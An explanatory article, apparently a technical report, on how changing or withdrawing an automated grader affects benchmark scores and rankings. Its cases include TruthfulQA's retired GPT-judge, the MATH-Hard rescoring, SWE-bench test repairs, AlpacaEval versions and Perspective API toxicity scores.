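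For right-or-wrong verdicts, $\phi$ can be the log-odds that a response passes. For scores from 1 to 10, $\phi$ is a position on an underlying continuous scale, and the model estimates the cut points between adjacent scores. The grader term measures severity, as in the many-facet Rasch model. The last term, which the basic Rasch model lacks, measures how a particular grader treats a particular system.

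When the grader changes, an older system that is right 70% of the time drops from 72 to 60, but the later system in the opening example drops only to 64.2. This 4.2-point difference is the grader-by-system effect, which the last term measures. The regression estimates these effects for all systems together, on its own scale, and gives a range of plausible values for each.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework only on simulated data, so their examples aren't evidence about real graders. In one example, two graders each score responses from two systems, one of them built on the same model as the grader. The estimates suggest that each grader favours its own model, but the ranges overlap, and Dubois and colleagues recommend collecting more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

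The paper also describes a test for effects too small to matter: an effect is negligible if its whole range lies within a chosen margin. A common margin is 0.18 either side of zero in log-odds, which is too wide for most leaderboards. The later system's score of 64.2 instead of 60 is a difference of 0.179 in log-odds, so a precise estimate of this 4.2-point error could be judged negligible. Maintainers should set the margin in points on their own scale.

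The regression can estimate $b_s$ only for systems that both graders have scored. For other systems, maintainers can use the spread of the estimated effects to allow for the unknown $b_s$. Dubois and colleagues treat individual graders as draws from a wider population, and the same approach would work for systems. If the standard deviation of $b_s$ is 2 points, maintainers should add 2² to the squared standard error of a converted score. In the earlier comparison of systems A and B with 1,000 anchors, this would widen the 95% interval for B's lead from 3.1–12.9 points to 1.7–14.3. The interval would still be too narrow if later systems differ more from the existing ones than the existing ones differ from one another.

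### Why rankings often survive

A ranking can stay the same even when every score changes, as it did in *Benchmark Factory*. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) had GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same 1,300 samples, and the rank correlation between any two graders was at least 0.847. The paper reports no family bias because the differences were at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. However, a difference of 0.12 on that scale equals 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

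*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) ranked search systems by the relevance of the passages they retrieved, using several automatic substitutes for human relevance labels. One substitute, a classifier, raised every system's score, but its ranking still correlated with the human-based one (Kendall's τ of roughly 0.85 to 0.88). Another used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, to decide which passages were relevant. It scored systems that searched in a similar way highest, and its ranking correlated negatively with the human-based one.

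Rankings stay the same when the gaps between systems are large compared with the spread of $b_s$. If $b_s$ is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, a change of grader has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reversing two systems that are 10 points apart, even if the benchmark has unlimited items. For two systems 1 point apart, the chance is 36%.

The gaps between leading systems are often smaller than a grader's preference for systems from its own family. Awuni and colleagues found an average own-family preference of 6.7 points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard based on pairwise comparisons. The median gap was 1.1 points. If maintainers can't have both the old and new graders score every new system, they should at least do so for those near the top.

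## TruthfulQA's withdrawn grader and its substitutes

The old grader for the free-response version of TruthfulQA stopped working in January 2024, so nobody can score a new system with both the old grader and a new one. Researchers have since used at least seven different models in its place, and they report all the resulting scores as TruthfulQA scores.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a system that always answered "I have no comment" would be 100% truthful. The benchmark therefore also scores whether each answer is informative. On a sample of the questions, 94% of a human participant's answers were true,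 and 87% were both true and informative. For the best system, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the figures were 58% and 21%.

### The original graders

Lin and colleagues graded their main results by hand and trained two automated graders as a cheaper alternative. The truthfulness grader, GPT-judge, was a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which OpenAI sold as Curie. They fine-tuned it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 answers from AI systems that people had labeled true or false. They trained the informativeness grader the same way.

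TruthfulQA tested GPT-judge by training it on three of four model families (GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA) and measuring its accuracy on the fourth. The paper's headline figure of 90% to 96% fits the largest model in each family, but accuracy ranged from 79.8% to 96.2% across all 19 combinations of model and prompt. The informativeness grader's accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 99.4%.

The table shows four of the 19. The last two columns can be calculated from the others if the published scores and accuracies come from the same verdicts.

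| System | True, human labels | True, GPT-judge | Accuracy | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt | 20.4% | 20.6% | 96.2% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 57.2% | 95.1% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-3 175B, long-form prompt | 35.7% | 40.5% | 79.8% | 19% | 22% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0% | 63.2% | 86.8% | 22% | 7% |

GPT-judge estimated total scores better than its accuracy suggests, because many of its errors cancelled out. Its score was within 2.2 points of the human score on 17 of the 19 combinations. But the first three rows are the same model with different prompts, and the grader's error rates rose sharply when that model gave long answers. In one case, GPT-judge marked an answer false that began with a joke about the monster being the largest animal in Loch Ness, then correctly named the Atlantic salmon.

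GPT-judge also did poorly on the human participant's answers, grading 89.5% of them correctly when passing every answer would have been 94% accurate. Recent chatbots' answers are more like the human participant's than GPT-2's, since they tend to be longer and most are true.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) provide a little evidence about the next generation of systems. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, they had answers from LLaMA-7B marked by people who did not know which version of the model had written them. Compared with these human marks, GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness, and the other grader underestimated informativeness.

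### How the graders disappeared

Lin and colleagues released the training data for GPT-judge, and other groups used it to fine-tune their own copies through OpenAI's service, as described in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). Scores in different papers could therefore come from slightly different graders even before the withdrawal.

In 2023, OpenAI told developers that models fine-tuned on its older GPT-3 bases would work only until January 4, 2024, and that they would have to fine-tune replacements on newer models such as babbage-002. *Old models are already gone*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a company email that lists Curie among the models to be shut down that day. The shutdown disabled every copy of GPT-judge at once, including copies made by groups unconnected to Lin and colleagues.

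### The Allen Institute's replacements

On February 7, 2024, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI uploaded a truthfulness grader, *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*, to Hugging Face. It also released an informativeness grader. Both are fine-tuned versions of the open-weight model Llama 2 7B. According to the truthfulness grader's model card, the institute chose an open model to make the evaluation more accessible and reproducible.

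The card names TruthfulQA as the training dataset but doesn't say how many examples the graders were trained on or which systems wrote them. It lists accuracy as the metric without giving a figure, and links to a code repository for the validation results. According to the card, the graders should work for new systems answering the same questions but may fail on new questions.

No response-by-response comparison of these graders with GPT-judge has been found. The closest is a remark in *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) that the Llama 2 grader "achieved similar results" to the original. The paper doesn't report how often the two graders gave different verdicts on the same answer, or which was stricter.

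### Other substitutes

Several groups trained their own graders. *Rowen* (2024) follows OpenAI's advice and fine-tunes babbage-002 on the original data, but still calls the result a GPT-Judge score. *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2024) uses Llama 3 8B and reports accuracies of 93% for truthfulness and 94% for informativeness. It scores each answer by the probability the grader assigns to "yes", so an answer can earn partial credit. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) uses Mistral 7B for a multilingual version of the benchmark and reports corresponding accuracies of 91.8% and 97.5%.

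Other groups prompt a general-purpose model instead. *LoFiT* (2024) and *TruthFlow* (2025) use GPT-4 and show it the reference answers, while *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3. The prompt in *SkillAggregation* (2024) contains only the question and the answer, so the grader has to rely on its own knowledge. That paper notes that no standard prompt exists for the task.

Few papers measure how these substitutes differ. Calvo Figueras and colleagues come closest, comparing graders with human labels for 400 English answers from four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 systems. The Allen Institute's grader had a kappa of 0.71. Four versions of a grader based on Gemma 2 9B ranged from 0.63 to 0.74, and one based on Llama 3.1 8B also had 0.71. If each grader passed about as many answers as people did, kappas of 0.63 and 0.74 correspond to roughly 82% and 88% agreement. In English, the Allen Institute's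 grader agreed with people about as well as the newer ones did, but its kappa fell to 0.20 in Basque.

Graders with similar kappas can differ in severity, and a grader's severity may also vary by system. The best Gemma grader gave Gemma 2 27B a score of 84.0% on the full English benchmark, while people marked 73% of its answers true. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 66.2% and 67%. Gemma's lead over Llama was about three times as large under the grader as under human marking, but people marked only 100 answers per system, so chance could explain much of the discrepancy.

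*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) compares the majority verdict of several prompted graders with the majority verdict of human annotators.

| System | True, human majority | True, grader majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 48% | −7 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 42% | −4 points |

The order of the three systems is the same, but Mistral's lead over Llama doubles from 5 points to 10.

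The informativeness graders that Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained agreed very poorly with people on chat systems' answers, and many identified no uninformative answers. Nearly all of these systems' answers are informative, which leaves few failures to detect and also lowers kappa. Their best grader reached a kappa of 0.78 on a base model, which has had no chat training and gives uninformative answers more often.

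### What the accuracy figures support

The reported accuracies suggest that a fine-tuned open model can grade about as accurately as Curie did, at least on short English answers. Its scores may still not be interchangeable with Curie's, because equally accurate graders can err in opposite directions. If GPT-judge was 90% accurate and a substitute 93% accurate on the same answers, their scores could differ by up to 17 points. The actual gap could be even larger, because each paper measured accuracy on different answers.

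The uncertainty is greater for systems whose writing differs from that in GPT-judge's training data. If 80% of a system's answers are true, GPT-judge would score it at about 73 with the error rates from the first row of the earlier table, and at about 67 with those for long-form answers. Nobody knows which rates would apply to a current chatbot, and they may fall outside this range. Singh and colleagues' results for mathematics graders suggest that substitutes fine-tuned on the same old answers may have similar trouble, though they won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

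The standard for human labels has also changed. Lin and colleagues gave each answer a truth score between 0 and 1 and counted it as true above a threshold. Calvo Figueras and colleagues used yes-or-no labels and told annotators to check any extra claims in long answers, since the original guidelines had been written for simpler ones. *HalluLens* (2025) also notes that some reference answers are wrong or outdated. A grader with current knowledge might correct these errors, while one trained on the 2021 labels would repeat them.

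Papers also differ in how they combine truth and informativeness into one score. Lin and colleagues reported the share of answers that were both true and informative, but *LoFiT* multiplies the two separate percentages. For GPT-3 with the "helpful" prompt, 58.1% of answers were true and 63.3% were informative, so the product is 36.8%. Only 21.4% were both, because many of the true answers were evasive. Comparing the two figures would therefore show a 15-point gain even if every verdict were the same.

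Large differences between TruthfulQA scores can still be meaningful when the grading differs. People marked 20.4% of GPT-3's answers true under the standard prompt and 73% of Gemma 2 27B's, and no plausible difference in marking would explain a gap that wide. But a 5-point difference between a GPT-judge score from 2023 and a substitute grader's score from 2025 is too small to interpret.

### A link that could still be built

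The best place to start is the set of about 15,500 human-labeled answers. That count matches 19 sets of 817, so the released data probably include every answer from all 19 combinations of model and prompt. A maintainer could run a new grader on these answers and compare its 19 total scores with those Lin and colleagues published for GPT-judge. This would cost little and would be enough to estimate a mean shift or a linear conversion.

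A substitute trained on the answers used to test it would look more accurate than it is, so the maintainer would have to retrain it with one model family held out at a time. Prompted models may have seen the public labels during training, which is harder to rule out.

The 19 GPT-judge scores range from 12% to 63%, and recent systems score higher. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports a score above that range: graders hosted by OpenAI rated 84% of Vicuna 13B's answers truthful. The paper gives only the scores, not the answers, so a maintainer would have to run Vicuna again and reproduce the original prompt. The prompt can greatly affect scores on this benchmark. Under human marking, GPT-3 175B scored between 12.5% and 58.1% depending on the prompt.

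Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* has item-level results for 150 systems, but they come from the multiple-choice version, which never used GPT-judge. Using them to link the graders' scores would require assuming that multiple-choice and free-response scores rise and fall together. A similar assumption worked poorly in Liao and colleagues' study of a teaching exam.

GPT-judge's verdicts on individual answers are missing. Without them, nobody can fill in the two-by-two table of old and new verdicts or tell whether a substitute reorders the answers. A research group that saved both the answers and GPT-judge's verdicts before January 2024 could still supply the table. Retraining babbage-002 on the original data would produce a grader similar to GPT-judge, but its verdicts would also need to be compared with GPT-judge's.

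### The two-choice version

In 2025, TruthfulQA's makers released a version in which the system chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer. A few lines of code can check the choice, so the scores no longer depend on any company's grading model.

The makers created the two-option version to fix a different fault. In the existing multiple-choice version, several wrong options can be paraphrases of one another, so a system could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out. To see whether systems had been doing this, the makers compared scores on the two versions. They expected capable systems to do better with more options if the extra ones gave useful clues, but nearly all systems did better with two. Guessing weakens this evidence, because it alone earns 50% with two options and 20% or less with five or six. Scores on the two versions were otherwise similar, and the makers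 concluded that past multiple-choice results are probably valid.

Scores on the two-choice version can't be compared with the old free-response scores. Recognising a true answer is easier than producing one, and a system that has to choose can't reply "I have no comment", so the distinction between truthful and informative answers disappears. Researchers can still compare an older system with a current one by running both on the two-choice version, if the older system is still available. The original GPT-3 models are not, because OpenAI shut them down together with the grader.

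## How leaderboards have handled a change of grader

After OpenAI withdrew TruthfulQA's grader, each research group chose its own substitute, and nobody had the authority to keep the scores consistent. A leaderboard's maintainers can make one decision for every system. They can rescore all systems with the new grader, start a new table, keep the old grader, or mix scores from both graders in one table.

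### Rescoring every system

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, contains 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. The prompt includes five worked examples that all introduce the answer with the same sentence. The old grader searched each response for that sentence, then converted the answer to symbolic form and compared it with the reference answer.

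Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that this grader marked many correct answers wrong. Some systems introduced the answer in their own words, so the grader did not find an answer to check. It also had trouble with intervals and matrices, and it treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader with a program called Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, about five million answers in total. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old grader couldn't read. If Math-Verify is roughly right, the old grader had marked wrong more than half of the Qwen models' correct answers and almost two thirds of the DeepSeek models'.

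No single formula for converting old scores to new ones could have replaced this rescoring. How often the old grader rejected correct answers depended on how each system formatted them, and the old scores don't show how answers were formatted. If a system's score rose from 10 to 29, adding the average gain of 5 points to its old score would leave it 14 points too low.

Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead on MATH-Hard, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the top four kept their places, but some models climbed 200 places or more. Hugging Face published the old and new top twenty side by side.

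The new scores also measure something slightly different, because the old grader rewarded systems for copying the format of the examples as well as for solving the problem. Hugging Face treats this as a fault because the test is supposed to measure mathematical ability, but a developer who needs answers in a fixed format might have found the old scores useful.

Hugging Face didn't say in the announcement whether it reused the models' stored answers or generated new ones. New answers would add some random variation on top of any score change caused by the grader. The leaderboard had reused stored answers for an earlier correction to its parser. MaziyarPanahi pointed out in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that one model's leaderboard score was much higher than its published item-level results implied. A maintainer replied that the team had recalculated the scores from the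 same answers but might not have updated the item-level files.

### Stricter tests for code

In SWE-bench, a coding agent has to fix a reported problem in a real Python project by submitting a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader runs the project's tests on the patched code, and a parser reads the log to find out which tests passed. An outside group (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *UTBoost*) added tests and repaired the parser, then rescored the patches behind two SWE-bench leaderboards as they stood on December 15, 2024.

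One item requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs, *x* and *y*. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each input separately. It passed the original test but fails the new one, because it raises an error when only *x* has a missing value.

GPT-4o wrote the additional tests. When an agent's patch and the official fix behaved differently on them, two people checked whether the original tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests for 23 of the 300 items in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those 23 Lite items, 170 of the 599 patches that had passed were wrong.

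Yu and colleagues also report how many errors each change exposed, so readers can partly separate the effects of the new tests from those of the new parser.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches exposed by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the new parser | 64 | 79 |
| Total, counting each patch once | 176 | 169 |

On Lite, the new parser exposed only 6 wrong patches that the new tests had missed. On Verified, the new parser and the new tests exposed almost entirely different wrong patches, so adding tests without repairing the parser would have missed nearly half of them.

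The rescoring changed the ranks of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified, but the changes were fairly small. No agent on Lite lost more than 2.7 points or moved more than three places in the published tables. On Verified, the leader, Amazon's Q Developer Agent, had been only four patches ahead of the runner-up, devlo. The rescoring lowered their scores from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

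All the reported corrections turn passes into fails. Adding tests can only change results in that direction, because a patch that already fails one test will still fail when there are more. A repaired parser could also pass patches that the old parser had wrongly failed, so maintainers who replace a parser should regrade the failures too.

The new tests may also be less complete for future agents. Yu and colleagues' method needs at least one patch that passed the original tests, so it couldn't check items that no agent had solved (about a quarter of Lite and 18% of Verified). If a stronger agent solves some of these items, only the original tests will check its patches.

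### Starting a new table

Some maintainers leave the old results in one table and start another for the new grader. They often change other parts of the benchmark at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in scores is due to the grader.

In *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a grader chooses between a system's response and a reference system's response to each of 805 instructions. A system's score is its win rate, the percentage of these comparisons it wins. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, made four changes.

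| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Grader's instruction | Rank the two responses | Answer with a single token |
| Verdict | Win or loss | Probability of a win |
| Reference system | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |

The reference system alone can make a huge difference. In the first version, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, Claude won 88.4% and ChatGPT won 86.1%. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse such comparisons, gives each system a strength and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference in strengths. If $\ell(A,B)$ is the log-odds that system $A$ beats system $B$, the model implies

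$$\ell(A,C) = \ell(A,B) - \ell(C,B)$$

ChatGPT's log-odds against text-davinci-003 are 1.82, and GPT-4's are 3.01. If GPT-4 were the reference, ChatGPT's log-odds would be −1.19, a win rate of 23%. Its score would fall by 63 points without any change in ChatGPT or the grader. Claude's win rate would fall to 27%, and its lead over ChatGPT would grow from 2.3 points to about 4. A stronger reference spreads out the scores of the top systems, which is one reason to change the reference.

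The new kind of verdict also changes scores. If the grader assigns a 0.6 probability to a system's response being the better one on every instruction, the system scores 100 under the first version's rule, which counts every comparison as a win, and 60 under the second version's.

AlpacaEval's software has separate settings for the grader and the reference system, so researchers can change one without changing the other. Its maintainers have published tables for several combinations. They also kept the original leaderboard and the old configuration available, and asked researchers to state which version they used.

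AlpacaEval's next change, in March 2024, was to add a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how often a system would win if its responses were as long as the reference system's. Under the original measure, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard responses rose from 50% to 64% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when it was prompted to be brief. Researchers can calculate the length-controlled rate from stored verdicts, without new grading. The change raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. The website still shows the original win rates.

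Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, also changed several parts at once. Its second version uses a different reference system and has 750 prompts instead of 500, so a difference between scores from the two versions can't be attributed to the grader.

Vectara ranks systems by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, meaning claims that the source text doesn't support. Its grader, a classifier called HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the first version dates from late 2023, and the second was announced in April 2024. The project page, *Hallucination Leaderboard*, gives rankings based on HHEM-2.1 and directs readers to a separate page for the previous leaderboard.

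Vectara later replaced the articles that systems have to summarise. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, a summary of the company's announcement, the set grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, and the prompt also changed. Vectara made these changes because systems had bunched together at the top of the old table. A system's hallucination rate could rise between versions because the new articles are longer or harder.

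Vectara also started a second leaderboard with another kind of grader. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a language model prompted with examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Systems on both leaderboards get a score from each grader. But FaithJudge's leaderboard also covers question answering and turning data into text, so comparing the two overall scores doesn't isolate the difference between the graders.

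### Agent Arena's change in October 2026

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, also runs Agent Arena, which ranks systems by how they behave in real sessions with users. One measure concerns the agent's use of bash, a language for typed computer commands. Arena previously used a set of rules to decide whether a failed command was the agent's mistake. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rules sometimes counted a search that found nothing as a failure and missed errors hidden by a chain of commands. On October 12, 2026, Arena replaced the rules with a language model that assesses each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error.

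Arena changed its scoring formula on the same day it replaced the grader. The old score measured how many turns a system took to recover after an error, and the new one measures failures per command. Suppose two systems each run 100 commands. System A makes one mistake and takes three turns to recover, while system B makes twenty mistakes and recovers from each in one turn. B ranks higher under the old formula and A ranks higher under the new one, even if both graders give identical verdicts.

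Arena renamed the measure from Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability, a sign to readers that the scores mean something different. It also promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier data. Arena wrote in the changelog that many models shifted, but not how far. Applying the new formula to the verdicts from the old rules would show how much of the movement came from the formula and how much from the grader.

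This change was one of three to Agent Arena's methods in seven weeks. Arena had changed the formula for another measure, Steerability, on September 30, and announced an update with new definitions on November 18. Any quoted Agent Arena score therefore needs a date.

### Keeping the old grader

Maintainers can avoid the problem for a while by continuing to use the old grader. The first version of Arena-Hard used a specific model, gpt-4-1106-preview, as its grader, according to Arena's original post. The grader compares each system's response to a prompt with the reference response twice, with the order swapped, which gives 1,000 verdicts per system. As long as OpenAI serves that model unchanged, researchers can add a system without rescoring the others.

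Other evaluation tools can use the same grader as a leaderboard, but their scores are comparable only if the rest of the scoring also matches. EvalScope's *AlpacaEval*, a page for one such tool, lists AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo grader as the default. The tool doesn't calculate length-controlled win rates, so its scores should be compared only with AlpacaEval's original win rates.

A frozen grader may grade newer systems' writing poorly, and its host can withdraw it, as happened with TruthfulQA's grader. For toxicity, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use downloadable models with clear version numbers until Perspective API has a successor.

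If Arena-Hard's first grader disappears, its verdicts will still be available, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* provides them for each of 72 systems on all 500 prompts.

### Mixing scores from different graders

HELM's maintainers unintentionally mixed toxicity scores from different versions of Perspective API. The rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues, described earlier, changed 13 systems' toxic shares and 24 places in the ranking.

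More ranks changed than scores because a system's rank can change even when its own score doesn't. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had a toxic share of 10.1% before and after the rescoring, but it fell three places as other systems' scores improved. On a different measure, based on the most toxic of a system's several continuations of each prompt, 18 scores and 21 ranks changed.

Research papers have also compared scores from different versions of a grader. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, scored 33.2% on the worst-continuation measure in its published paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months after the paper's acceptance, the score was 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had taken its scores for competing methods from earlier work, which used an older version of the grader. When all the text was scored with the same version, UDDIA compared less favorably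 with most of those methods than it had in the paper.

Rescoring only part of the data can introduce a new error. RealToxicityPrompts uses Perspective API twice, first to sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups and then to score the systems' continuations. If researchers rescore the continuations but keep the old groups, the toxic group still contains thousands of prompts that the newer version of the API scores as non-toxic. Systems then look less toxic than they do when both steps use the same version.

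No conversion of the old scores could have made them comparable with the new ones. The toxicity score of the harmless prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while the score of a prompt containing an obscene insult rose from 0.11 to 0.89. About 10,000 prompts were relabeled from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 were relabeled the other way.

Even two scores from the same version of Perspective API may not be comparable. The service returns a score for the whole text and scores for sections of it. RealToxicityPrompts used the whole-text score, but HELM used the score of the first section. HELM also generated 5 continuations per prompt instead of 25 and counted identical toxic continuations only once.

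Pozzobon and colleagues advised HELM to rescore a fixed control set whenever it added a system. If the control scores changed, the maintainers would rescore every earlier system and mark or remove any they couldn't rescore.

For toxicity benchmarks, that advice can be followed only until Perspective API shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access or larger quotas in February, so only existing users can still rescore old text, within their current quotas. HELM is also winding down, and its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, now refers to a maintenance mode policy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealToxicityPrompts* preserves item-level results for 42 of its systems.

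Mixing sources can work better if maintainers measure the difference between them and correct for it. Arena did this in May 2026, though its graders were people. Its leaderboards had relied on votes from users who chose to compare two anonymous systems. Since March, Arena had also been turning 10% of its ordinary one-system chats into comparisons, and it wanted to count those votes.

The new votes had two biases. Users favoured the response on the left, and they favoured systems from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form,

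$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\, d + \eta\, o$$

where $P$ is the probability that the left-hand system $A$ beats $B$, and the $\theta$ terms are the systems' strengths. The variable $d$ marks votes from the new source and $o$ marks whether either system shares a company with the earlier conversation. Fitting the model to old and new votes together estimates the biases and removes them from the strengths.

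This correction is possible because the two sources contain votes on many of the same systems. It covers only the two biases that Arena identified. The new votes also come from conversations that are longer, harder and involve more coding, so a system that is good at those tasks can still rise when Arena includes those votes.

### Comparing the four policies

| Policy | Cost | What readers can compare | What maintainers should disclose |
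|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore everything | One run of the new grader over every stored response | All systems, under the new grader | Old and new scores, and any system they couldn't rescore |
| Start a new table | Low at first, but old systems need rescoring or rerunning to appear in it | Systems within one table | Every part of the benchmark that changed |
| Keep the old grader | Almost nothing until the grader disappears | Old and new systems | The grader's known errors and expected retirement date |
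| Mix scores | Nothing, unless they measure and correct the difference | Only systems that the same version scored | Which grader produced each score |

Rescoring usually costs little compared with generating the responses. AlpacaEval's maintainers put the price of grading one system at less than $10, so regrading a hundred systems would cost less than $1,000. Human graders would cost far more, about $300 per 1,000 comparisons. For SWE-bench, writing the new tests cost an average of $1.60 per item, and running them on the official fixes and the agents' patches took 300 hours.

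Rescoring changes published results, so a developer who reported an old MATH-Hard score in a paper can no longer find it on the leaderboard. Maintainers can solve this problem by keeping the old score in a second column. Yu and colleagues similarly printed the complete old and new tables side by side.

None of these leaderboards has published a formal equating of its old and new graders, or even a concordance. AlpacaEval comes close with the regression behind its length-controlled win rates, which can predict how a system would do against a different reference system, but the grader stays the same. Arena's correction for its new votes is the nearest equivalent for a change of grader.

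In the SWE-bench Lite tables, the 44 agents lost an average of 1.2 points. A simple conversion that subtracts 1.2 from every old score puts 35 of them within a point of their new score. This probably overstates how accurate the conversion would be for other agents, because the 1.2 was calculated from the same 44. Neighbouring agents are often less than a point apart, and subtracting a constant can't reproduce any of the 18 changes in rank. The conversion would be good enough for describing progress over a year, but not for deciding which agent is in tenth place.

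Few of these leaderboards show how uncertain their comparisons are. AlpacaEval's main table gives a standard error for each win rate, up to 1.7 points, but this covers only the uncertainty from the choice of instructions. Maintainers who have rescored some systems with the new grader could note the typical change in score below the table.

### Records to keep before the next change

| Record | What it makes possible |
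|---|---|
| Every response, in full | Running any later grader on the same text |
| Every verdict, with the grader's complete reply | Comparing two graders on single responses |
| Exact grader version and scoring date | Detecting scores that came from different versions |
| Instruction and sampling settings | Repeating the old grading while the model is available |
| Parser and scoring code | Correcting a fault without calling the model again |

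For each instruction, AlpacaEval's files contain both responses, the names of the systems that wrote them, the name of the grader's configuration, the verdict and the grader's unprocessed reply. If someone finds a fault in the parser, the maintainers can apply a corrected version to the stored replies at almost no cost.

The recorded grader version needs to identify one fixed model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change. A researcher who records only that name can't later show that two scores came from the same grader. If the host provides no version number, as with Perspective API, the scoring date is the best substitute.

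Code needs a version number too. Hartmann and colleagues praise the *lm-evaluation-harness*, a widely used program for running benchmarks, because contributors raise a task's version number and log the date and reason whenever a change would affect its results. But a version number helps only if it is published with the score. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user of the harness asks which version of the code the Open LLM Leaderboard used, because the latest version gave different scores. In the user's output, the summary line for MATH-Hard lists the version as "N/A".

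A written description of the scoring rule can't replace the code. The RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more, whereas its code requires more than 0.5. Perspective API read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Maintainers should therefore store the exact text the grader received as well as the full response.

When the grader changes, maintainers should save the new verdicts beside the old ones instead of overwriting them, and update the scores and item-level files together. Otherwise users will find mismatches like the one in Llama 3.1's MATH-Hard results and have to ask which set is current.
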